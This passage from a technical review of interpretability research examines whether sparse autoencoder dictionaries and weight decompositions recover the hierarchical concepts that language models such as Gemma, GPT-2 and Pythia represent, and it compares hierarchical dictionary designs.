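The held-out test avoids this problem and gives the strongest of the remaining findings. In the WordNet experiments, held-out words averaged close to 1 with the real vectors and about 0 with shuffled ones. High dimension can't explain this difference, because both sets of vectors have the same number of dimensions and the same lengths.

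The basic test was already in the first version of Park and colleagues' paper, so it was not a reply to Golechha and colleagues. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 80% of the words and tested it on the other 20%, using random words from the vocabulary for comparison. In the later version, they changed the split to 70% and 30% and added the shuffled vectors.

Sibling concepts provide another test, because "mammal" and "bird" can resemble each other without having any words in common. On the orthogonal view, both vectors contain the "animal" vector, so their cosine should be well above 0. Park and colleagues found that similarity between concept vectors, including siblings, followed the distances in WordNet. After shuffling, siblings were nearly perpendicular.

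Parents and children remained similar after shuffling, as in the invented hierarchy. The cosine between "blegg" and "lant" is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58,$$

while the cosine between "lant" and "nant" is 0. A high cosine between parent and child therefore needs the same precautions as a right angle if the child's words helped to define the parent.

The two surviving findings rule out high dimension as a full explanation, but they don't show that Gemma represents one concept as containing another. Sibling similarity is symmetrical, so it can show that mammals and birds are close but not that both are animals. Nava and Wyart also reproduced the right angles from word co-occurrence alone. Shuffling the vectors removes co-occurrence information along with everything else about the words, so the shuffling test can't rule out co-occurrence as the cause.

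Gangloff compared the model with word statistics more directly. The baseline represented each mathematical text by its words and pairs of adjacent words, with more weight on distinctive ones. It distinguished texts about one concept from other texts better than the model's concept vectors did, scoring 0.98 against 0.72–0.79, where 0.5 is chance. With both methods, a text scored lower on a concept the further that concept was from the text's own concept in the graph of definitions. Once Gangloff subtracted what the word statistics could predict, the model's scores no longer fell with distance. For these concepts, the vocabulary of the texts was enough to explain the similarity between neighbouring concepts.

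### A test fixed in advance

Researchers can also guard against chance patterns by making a specific prediction and settling on the test before applying it to new concepts. Zhang does this for SAE dictionaries in *HiPACE*.

HiPACE uses "absorption" to mean that a dictionary represents a whole family by one shared parent direction instead of by separate children. In *A is for Absorption*, the term means that a child latent keeps its parent from firing, so evidence for one kind of absorption is not evidence for the other.

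The theory considers an input on which $k$ children of the same parent are active, such as a text about apples, bananas and pears. Each child is the sum of a parent direction of length 1 and its own direction of length $\alpha$, all at right angles. The SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. With a latent for each child, it reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. With only a parent latent, it pays the penalty once but loses the $k$ specific parts, for a total cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when

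$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three fruits with $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.375$. The boundary is higher for children that differ more, so merging them is worthwhile only with a stronger penalty.

On artificial data, the boundary lay within about 5% of the predicted value for all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. This test only calculated the loss for each of the two options, without training any SAE, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. When Zhang trained SAEs on 16 of the combinations, the switch occurred at the predicted sparsity level or an adjacent one in 12. The four exceptions all had 16 children, and their dictionaries contained both a parent latent and latents for the differences.

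The main test used Pythia-160m, a public SAE with about 32,000 latents, and families from WordNet. For each family, Zhang measured how well the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent direction, then subtracted the average match for the children. The theory predicts a smaller difference in families with a higher boundary, where the SAE should be less likely to merge the children.

Zhang developed this measure on 50 families, choosing a different way to calculate the parent direction for each of two layers. The measure and all other parts of the analysis then stayed fixed for a new set of families, which excluded the parent concepts from the original set. These are the rank correlations between the gap and the predicted boundary, after allowing for family size:

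| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| used to develop the measure | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| new families | −0.61 | −0.91 |

Zhang also made 500 random versions of the new families by replacing their children with children from other families. None gave as strong a correlation as the real families at either layer. For a different measure at layer 11, which was not one of the main two, the real correlation fell within the random range, so a measure can fail this control. Using new families makes this a stricter test than the shuffled vectors in the Gemma experiments, because a result tuned to the first 50 families would probably have failed on them.

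But this was Zhang's second measure. The first, which Zhang had registered, recorded how often the words in a family had the same most active latent. The theory required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. Zhang attributes this mainly to family size, since a single latent can account for a larger share of a small family by chance. Testing the second measure on new families protects against the possibility that it fit the old ones by accident, but the original prediction still failed.

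With family size accounted for, the predicted boundary depends mainly on how much the children differ from each other. The high correlations may therefore show only that closely related children have a clearer shared direction in the dictionary, which could happen without the trade-off in the theory. The SAE had a fixed limit on active latents and no adjustable penalty, so the experiment did not test what happens when $\lambda$ crosses the boundary. The random siblings also didn't match the real ones in word frequency or spelling similarity, and these differences could contribute to the result.

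Finally, Zhang tested whether the directions affect the model's output. Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 raised the score for the correct parent category by a median of 0.052 relative to alternatives. Reversing the direction lowered the score by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. Adding a child direction raised the score by the same 0.052. The directions therefore carry information about the family that influences Pythia's output, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the general concept from the effects of the specific ones.

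## Is there one correct level of detail?

In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, San Francisco had one, two or eleven latents, depending on the size of the dictionary. Even if all three dictionaries reflect meaning, it isn't obvious which of them, if any, divides concepts the way the model does.

One hypothesis is that the most finely split features are the real units and broad latents only summarise them, as in the "true features" conjecture. The other is that the model has a smaller set of basic parts and narrow latents combine them.

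*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second hypothesis with coloured shapes. For three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE is sparser but contains no new information.

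If the finest features are the real units, narrow latents should contain information that smaller dictionaries lack, and they should not be divisible any further. If narrow latents are instead combinations, their decoder directions should be sums of a few directions that many latents share and that smaller dictionaries already contain.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in a small dictionary for GPT-2 and latents for individual days in a much larger one. The weekday direction was close to the average of the day directions. It could be a rough summary of seven separate features or a part that all seven share. The cosine similarities could be the same in either case, so they are not enough to decide between the two.

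### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. Because a reconstruction is a sum over latents, a researcher can add a latent from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably had the information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

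They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They called a latent "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. Bussmann and Leask report what happened when they added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

| Group | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
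|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By these counts, 43% of the latents are novel and 57% are reconstruction latents, although the post's summary gives about 35% and 65%. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and its classification doesn't match the measured effect on the error for 310 latents, a fifth of the total. Adding the latent reduced the error for 59% of them.

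One novel latent was active on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, was one for words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%.

Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Most of these swaps raised the error slightly, but nearly all lowered L0. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. They found novel latents at every step. The method also worked on a pair of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with a threshold of 0.4.

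Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". If a latent combines two parts that are equally long and at right angles, its cosine with each part is 0.71, just above the threshold. If it combines three such parts, its cosine with each is only 0.58, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. Such combinations can't explain most of the novel latents, because adding one should raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did.

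Larger dictionaries therefore contain new information, as the first hypothesis predicts, but they also repeat much of what smaller ones contain. Bussmann and Leask built a dictionary by collecting only the novel latents from successively larger SAEs. It had 40,214 latents and reconstructed activation vectors better than the SAE with 98,304. The comparison is not quite fair, because dictionaries built this way have a much higher L0, meaning more active latents, which usually improves reconstruction.

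### Taking latents apart

To test whether narrow latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that reconstructs the decoder directions of another SAE instead of activation vectors. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE trained on GPT-2.

It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby was split into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with "R", among others. The direction for the Android operating system was split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less plausibly, Californian cities.

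*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* found that many meta-latents closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. It also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from ordinary SAEs of 768 to 6,144 latents, then retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse. A few latents from a small dictionary can therefore replace the meta-latents that make up a narrow latent, as the second hypothesis predicts.

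Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and indivisible. Stitching shows that their smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that the latents of their larger ones are divisible. Enlarging a dictionary to fill its gaps also adds more divisible latents, so there may be no size at which a dictionary is complete and all its latents are indivisible. However, Leask and colleagues studied only two models, and their dictionaries were all much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

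### Would any correlated set have parts?

A meta-SAE might find apparent parts in any set of similar directions. If the directions for the seven days of the week had equal lengths and pairwise cosines of 0.5, a meta-latent along their average would account for 4/7, or about 57%, of each direction's squared length, even if the model had no weekday feature. The GPT-2 meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so this figure alone doesn't show that the parts are real.

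Leask and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, and meta-latents such as "science" and "Germany" would easily distinguish an Einstein latent from those. A harder test would include a latent for another German physicist, such as Max Planck.

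The way features share parts is better evidence. The "Einstein" feature shares one part with features for scientists, another with features for German names, and a third with features for words that start with a capital E. A single cluster of closely packed features would not produce this pattern. However, word statistics might, because Einstein's name appears near words about both physics and Germany. The pattern therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts.

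Bart and colleagues tested whether the parts have separate effects on the model. The GPT-2 dictionary had one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, so swapping them replaces the whole city. Using meta-latents, they found a combination that moved GPT-2's predictions towards a Tokyo that is still in Japan but where people speak French and use the euro. This supports the second hypothesis, but the study was informal, covered three cities, and did not check for wider side effects.

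The parts also depend on how researchers look for them. Bart and colleagues used two methods to link latents in the large dictionary. One linked latents that shared a meta-latent, and the other linked latents that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only about 29% of the links agreed between the two methods. The researchers suspect that meta-latents are no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size, and do not claim that they are the true atoms.

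"Einstein" may also have parts that a meta-SAE can't find. Science, fame and Germany fit Planck too, so a model that tells the two apart needs something specific to each. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents has little room for parts that only one of 49,152 directions uses. The unexplained 45% of the variance could include such parts as well as noise. "Einstein" would then resemble "dog" in the orthogonal view, with several shared parts and one of its own, and neither hypothesis would be entirely right.

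Levinson (2026) turned the test into a training method in *MetaSAEs*. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, which is penalized when its decoder directions are easy to break down. On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the main measure of overlap between latents by 7.5%. Replacing activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. At least some combined latents can therefore be avoided with a small additional increase in the model's loss, though the reduction in overlap was also small.

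### Agreement between random seeds

A canonical set would also have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

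Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, while two with about 131,000 each shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The cosine similarity between that latent and its closest match in another SAE was about 0.10.

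Agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew, whereas the first hypothesis suggests that larger dictionaries should converge on the same final list. The hypothesis could still hold if that list is much longer than any of these dictionaries, because each run may then pick up different rare features. Consistent with this, the most rarely active latents tended to appear in only one SAE. The second hypothesis can also explain the disagreement, because a few basic parts allow a huge number of combinations and each run could learn different ones.

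The training method matters as well. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries trained with different seeds. Their dictionaries were smaller, with 3,072 latents, and a match required only one similar decoder direction. They also used ReLU and an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent across seeds than keeping only the $k$ largest latents. The 30% figure is therefore not a fixed property of Llama 3 8B.

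Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is only one efficient dictionary. If every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ atoms with distinct enough directions, every exact dictionary needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs, and any exact dictionary with fewer latents than atoms needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

The theorem excludes cases like the coloured shapes, where each input needs only one of the nine combined latents instead of two separate ones. It assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs and that their strengths vary freely. A "blue square" latent contains its two parts in a fixed ratio, so it can't reproduce an input with a weak "blue" and a strong "square". The same assumption rules out parents and children, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique answer for a hierarchy.

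### A task with few features to find

Bereska and colleagues tested whether feature counts level off, because they might instead behave like the measured length of a coastline, which can keep increasing as the ruler gets shorter. Their small networks learned three four-bit parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even.

If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation, their count of effective features is

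$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two equally active latents count as 2, while two latents with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. If an SAE replaces one latent with ten equally active ones, together they can add up to ten times as much to the count as the original did.

As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents, the feature count levelled off only if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues warn that the count also depends on the design of the sparse autoencoder, so they recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of treating the plateau as the true number of features.

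### Decomposing the weights

An SAE can split a latent freely because nothing ties its latents to the model's computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead decompose the model's weights, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They apply it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

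$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of its input lies along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between. The model's output should stay nearly the same in every case. Training checks this with random values of $r_c$ and with values that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low and discourage any one of them from being important too often.

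This penalizes needless splitting. Suppose part of the model responds to the canine direction, and the decomposition replaces it with two copies, one marked as important only on dogs and the other only on wolves. On a dog, the first copy alone gives the right output. But the wolf copy also responds to the canine direction, so if training leaves it on, the output is twice as large as it should be. An SAE can avoid this problem because its encoder switches the wolf latent off on dogs, and training never switches it back on.

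Bushnaq and colleagues' main decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents. They also ran the method with half, twice and four times that capacity. All four runs used 6,500–7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once per million tokens, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. By contrast, transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested, about 4,000 and 32,000.

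They also checked for splitting directly, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In a 4,000-latent transcoder, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was only 2.7%.

### Does a stable count show the correct level?

The number of subcomponents stays flat as capacity grows, which is good evidence that extra capacity alone does not make VPD split them. It is weaker evidence that they are the model's real units, because a method can find the same number of subcomponents each time but different ones.

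Between VPD runs with different seeds, a subcomponent's best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions it writes to and 0.52 for those it reads from. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.61–0.81, so VPD, which has a stable count, agrees less between runs than transcoders, which split. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.35–0.44. VPD's low agreement also weakens the 2.7% result, because subcomponents that rarely have one match above 0.5 will even more rarely have two.

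The level where the number of subcomponents settles also depends on the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a penalty on frequent importance produces fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. The count also depends on the cut-off for calling a subcomponent active, and with a different cut-off they count 9,972 in the main decomposition. They can also group subcomponents into larger components, but another setting then controls how coarse the groups are.

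The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. A longer search for damaging values of $r_c$ found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that drastically changed the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition. They suggest that it may have a range of equally good ones, all faithful to how it computes. If so, a stable count of pieces would show how many a good description needs under given penalties, but not how to divide the network into them.

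### Choosing a level to suit the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. When they used a single latent to classify text in eight datasets, the best size varied by dataset. When they removed one concept and measured the effect on the others, smaller dictionaries tended to do better. Training a nested dictionary, which contains several sizes, would postpone the choice.

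Bart and colleagues compare the levels of detail to atoms and molecules, or cells and organisms, each useful for different questions. In their example, replacing Tokyo with Paris calls for a latent for each city, while changing only Tokyo's language and currency calls for smaller parts.

This approach works for tasks with a measurable result. It helps less with a more ambitious goal that Paulo and Belrose mention, which is to list all of a model's features in order to check, for example, that the model will never lie. That goal requires a complete dictionary, and good performance on a particular task doesn't show that a dictionary is complete.

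## Can a dictionary built as a tree recover the model's own hierarchy?

The latents of an ordinary SAE form an unordered list, so researchers have to look for parent and child latents after training. Since 2025, several groups have built levels into the dictionary, so that a general latent stays active when a specific one does. Most of these designs reduce absorption. It is harder to show that the resulting trees match the model's own hierarchy, because a method designed to return a tree may return one whether or not the model organizes its concepts that way.

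### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, placed dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. Their largest had 65,536 latents. Its first 2,048 latents also had to work as a dictionary on their own, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

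$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. The formula omits a small term that discourages dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last latents contribute to just one, so training tends to put general concepts first.

The parent and child from the absorption calculation show why this helps. An instance of the child is $p + c$. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, while the outer one contains both. If the parent latent is active, the inner reconstruction lacks only $c$, so its squared error is 1. If the child latent has absorbed the parent, the parent latent stays off, so the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2.

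With an L1 penalty on each dictionary, as in the team's toy experiment, absorption still reduces the penalty by $0.59\lambda$ in the outer dictionary and by $\lambda$ in the inner one. It therefore lowers the total loss only if $1.59\lambda > 1$, that is, if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

The toy experiment used 20 features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, parent latents were inactive when their children were active. In the nested version, the parent latents stayed active, and the decoder directions nearly matched the true features.

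Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female words still activated on both names.

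The strength of the effect depends on how the designer weights the levels. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger dictionaries more weight, the reconstruction degraded the language model's predictions less, but absorption increased. Using ten levels instead of five slightly reduced absorption but made the latents harder to interpret.

### Hedging in the coarse levels

The calculation above assumed that the inner latent points exactly along $p$. However, a single latent can lower the error further by leaning towards the child. In an example from *Feature Hedging*, the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. A latent along $p$ leaves an average squared error of 0.05, all of it from the missing child. For a latent that projects each input onto its own direction, the best direction is the strongest eigenvector of

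$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries give how often the parent occurs, how often the child occurs, and how often they occur together. This eigenvector points along $p + 0.24c$ and lowers the error to 0.038. The SAE that the researchers trained agreed with this, since the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's.

A dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features, which is called hedging. Hedging results from minimizing reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which results from encouraging sparsity. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging between a parent and child feature, because the child never occurs without the parent. Adding a component of the child to the parent's latent therefore does not make that latent active more often. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one acquires a negative component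 of the other.

An "animal" latent that favours dogs over other animals would fail Park and colleagues' steering requirement. It could still be active on every animal, so a test for absorption would not reveal the problem.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of the new features, their decoder directions should move as the new latents take over those parts. They measured this movement along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging occurred at every size but was far worse at 4,096 latents and below.

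The innermost level of the Matryoshka SAE has only 2,048 latents. *Feature Hedging* concludes that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. It also finds that adjusting the weights of the levels balances the two problems better but eliminates neither.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is too low, as it can when it has too few latents in total. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* attributes this mixing to hedging too. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can therefore contain different mixtures if their L0 differs.

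### A small dictionary for each general latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, based their design on the theory of Park and colleagues, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus a difference. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, works in three steps:

1. A top-level SAE activates its 32 strongest latents.
2. Each active latent $j$ maps the activation vector into its own small space of four or eight dimensions.
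3. A small SAE in that space activates one of 16 or 64 "sublatents", which add detail to the general latent.

The reconstruction is the sum of both kinds of contribution:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }32}\Big(z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}x\big)\Big).$$

The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps into the small space, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps back. A sublatent for corgis can be active only if the "dog" latent is, so it cannot keep that latent from activating, though a different top-level latent still could. The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so the general latents have to be useful without their sublatents.

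The H-SAE had less absorption than an ordinary top-k SAE and fewer duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token in each language. With the H-SAE, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the English and French sets, compared with 9.8 with the ordinary SAE.

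The H-SAE also reconstructed activation vectors better than the ordinary SAE, but this isn't evidence that the hierarchy is correct, because the H-SAE can have up to 64 active units, 32 at each level, while the ordinary SAE had 32.

The examples also include relations other than "is a kind of". A general latent for marriage has a sublatent for divorce, and a general latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. The design ensures that a sublatent is active only when its parent is, but it doesn't determine how the two concepts are related.

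### Matching pursuit

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once from the same activation vector. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead adapted matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one after another. At each step it finds the decoder direction $d_j$ with the largest dot product with the remaining vector $r_t$, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

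$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j\cdot r_t)\,d_j.$$

Since $d_j$ has length 1, $d_j\cdot r_{t+1} = 0$. The residual $r_{t+1}$ is at right angles to the latent just selected, so the next latent has to explain something else.

Suppose a dog's activation vector is $3a + 2k + d$, with a strong animal part, a weaker canine part and a still weaker dog-specific part. If the dictionary has one latent for each part, the algorithm selects "animal", then "canine", then "dog". This dictionary stores the differences between levels, as Park and colleagues recommend.

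Costa and colleagues tested the method on artificial data generated from a known tree. In that data, directions from different levels were at right angles, while directions on the same level could be similar. Of the SAEs they compared, only theirs recovered both patterns. Their main tests on real networks used vision models and vision-language models.

The algorithm does not guarantee this order on other data. If the dictionary also has a latent along the whole dog vector, its dot product with the input is $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$, larger than the 3 for "animal". The algorithm then selects the dog latent first, which leaves no residual for the "animal" latent to reconstruct. This may be why Cao and colleagues found more absorption and splitting in matching pursuit SAEs for GPT-2 small than in ordinary top-k ones, although the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activation vectors best.

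### A forest of linked dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE had to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. Most latents in each larger SAE had a parent in the next smaller one, so the latents formed a forest of many separate trees.

If $f_p(x)$ is the parent's contribution to its own dictionary's reconstruction, the loss includes the term

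$$\Big\|f_p(x)-\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{children}} f_c(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

with a weight of 0.01. If a child is active while its parent and siblings are silent, this term equals the squared length of the child's contribution. Training also replaces some latents at random with the sum of their children, at a rate of 5%, and the reconstruction should remain accurate when it does so.

Training updates the links every 5,000 steps. Each latent's parent is the latent in the smaller dictionary whose encoder vector is most similar to its own, except that the 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

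One tree starts with a latent for time in general. Its children separate the daily timescale from longer periods. The daily branch contains latents for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for parts of the day such as morning.

Children in this forest replace their parent, whereas in the H-SAE they add to it. Replacement causes a problem in the dog and wolf example because the "canine" latent has only one decoder direction, but it should match the whole dog vector on a dog and the whole wolf vector on a wolf. If the two animals are equally common, the best direction still leaves a squared error of 0.5 out of 3 on each. The constraint can reach zero only if dog and wolf have the same direction. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that weighting the constraint too heavily makes reconstruction worse.

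### Tree SAE and its second condition

A latent that is active only when its parent is need not share the parent's meaning. In Cao and colleagues' case study, the activity test (activation coverage) accepted a political latent as a child of a time latent. They therefore add a reconstruction condition: both latents' directions have to help represent the child's concept. To estimate that concept's direction, $d_c^*$, they train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent is active. The score is

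$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. Taking the minimum means that a good match for the child cannot compensate for an unrelated parent.

In the case study, the probes for the time latent's two genuine children matched its direction better than almost any other latent's direction in the dictionary. The political latent's probe matched the time latent's direction much less well. Cao and colleagues also tested ten supposed children of the very common latent that had no clear meaning. That latent's direction matched all ten probes poorly, ranking only within the top 20,000 or so of about 24,600 latents.

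The reconstruction condition is not sufficient either. One of the time latent's children represented "Monday", but another latent matched the Monday probe better than the time latent did. That latent was active on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", which Cao and colleagues interpret as numerical prefixes. It would have looked like the better parent on this score alone, so they also require the activity test.

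Tree SAE enforces the activity test by letting a child latent be active only if its assigned parent is. The latents form two or four levels, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors from the first level alone, the first two levels together, and so on.

A simplified version of Cao and colleagues' proof shows how this encourages the second condition. Let the child's concept have length 1, and let the parent and child latents be at right angles to each other, with cosines $S_p$ and $S_c$ to the concept. The parent alone leaves an error of $1-S_p^2$, and both together leave $1-S_p^2-S_c^2$. An ordinary SAE counts only the second error, so it can reach zero with $S_p = 0$ and $S_c = 1$, where the parent has nothing to do with the child. Tree SAE counts both:

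$$2-2S_p^2-S_c^2.$$

This is 1 if the parent is unrelated, 0.5 if the two latents contribute equally, and 0 if the parent represents the child's concept by itself. So the loss discourages unrelated parents, but for a single child it also favours a parent that makes the child unnecessary, though a parent with several different children can't match all of them.

The probe learns from the latent's own activity, so $d_c^*$ is the direction of whatever the latent detects. A high score shows that the parent and child fit together within the dictionary, but the language model may not use the concept.

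### How the designs compare

The table compares each design with an ordinary SAE from the same study. Figures in brackets are for the ordinary SAE.

| Design and tester | Model, latents and L0 | Absorption | Splitting | Reconstruction | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE, Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; 65,536; L0 of 40 | 0.05 (0.49) | 1 latent per letter (3) | 70% of variance (72%) | similar |
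| H-SAE, Muchane and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20; several sizes, such as about 16,000 with 16 sublatents each; 32 active at the top level | lower | no separate figure | better | similar or better in examples |
| Feature forest, Luo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13; 16,384 in the largest dictionary; L0 of about 51 | 0.08 (0.16) | not measured | 71.0% of variance (71.2%) | 0.87 (0.86) |
| Matching pursuit, Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 5; about 24,600; L0 varies by input | higher | more | better | lower |
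| Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 5; about 24,600; L0 of 32–80 | lower | less | better | similar |

The designs cannot be ranked from these rows, because absorption differs by a factor of three even between the two ordinary SAEs with absorption figures, which also have different dictionary sizes, layers and L0. The forest's benefit also depended on dictionary size. In its smallest dictionary, absorption was slightly higher than in the ordinary SAE, at 0.017 compared with 0.012.

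Cao and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting at the main dictionary size, and Tree SAEs did better in a dictionary a quarter as large. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately, but had more dead latents.

The interpretability scores usually measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found that nested SAEs scored lower than ordinary ones on layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, whereas Bussmann and colleagues had found that the two types scored similarly on layer 12. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

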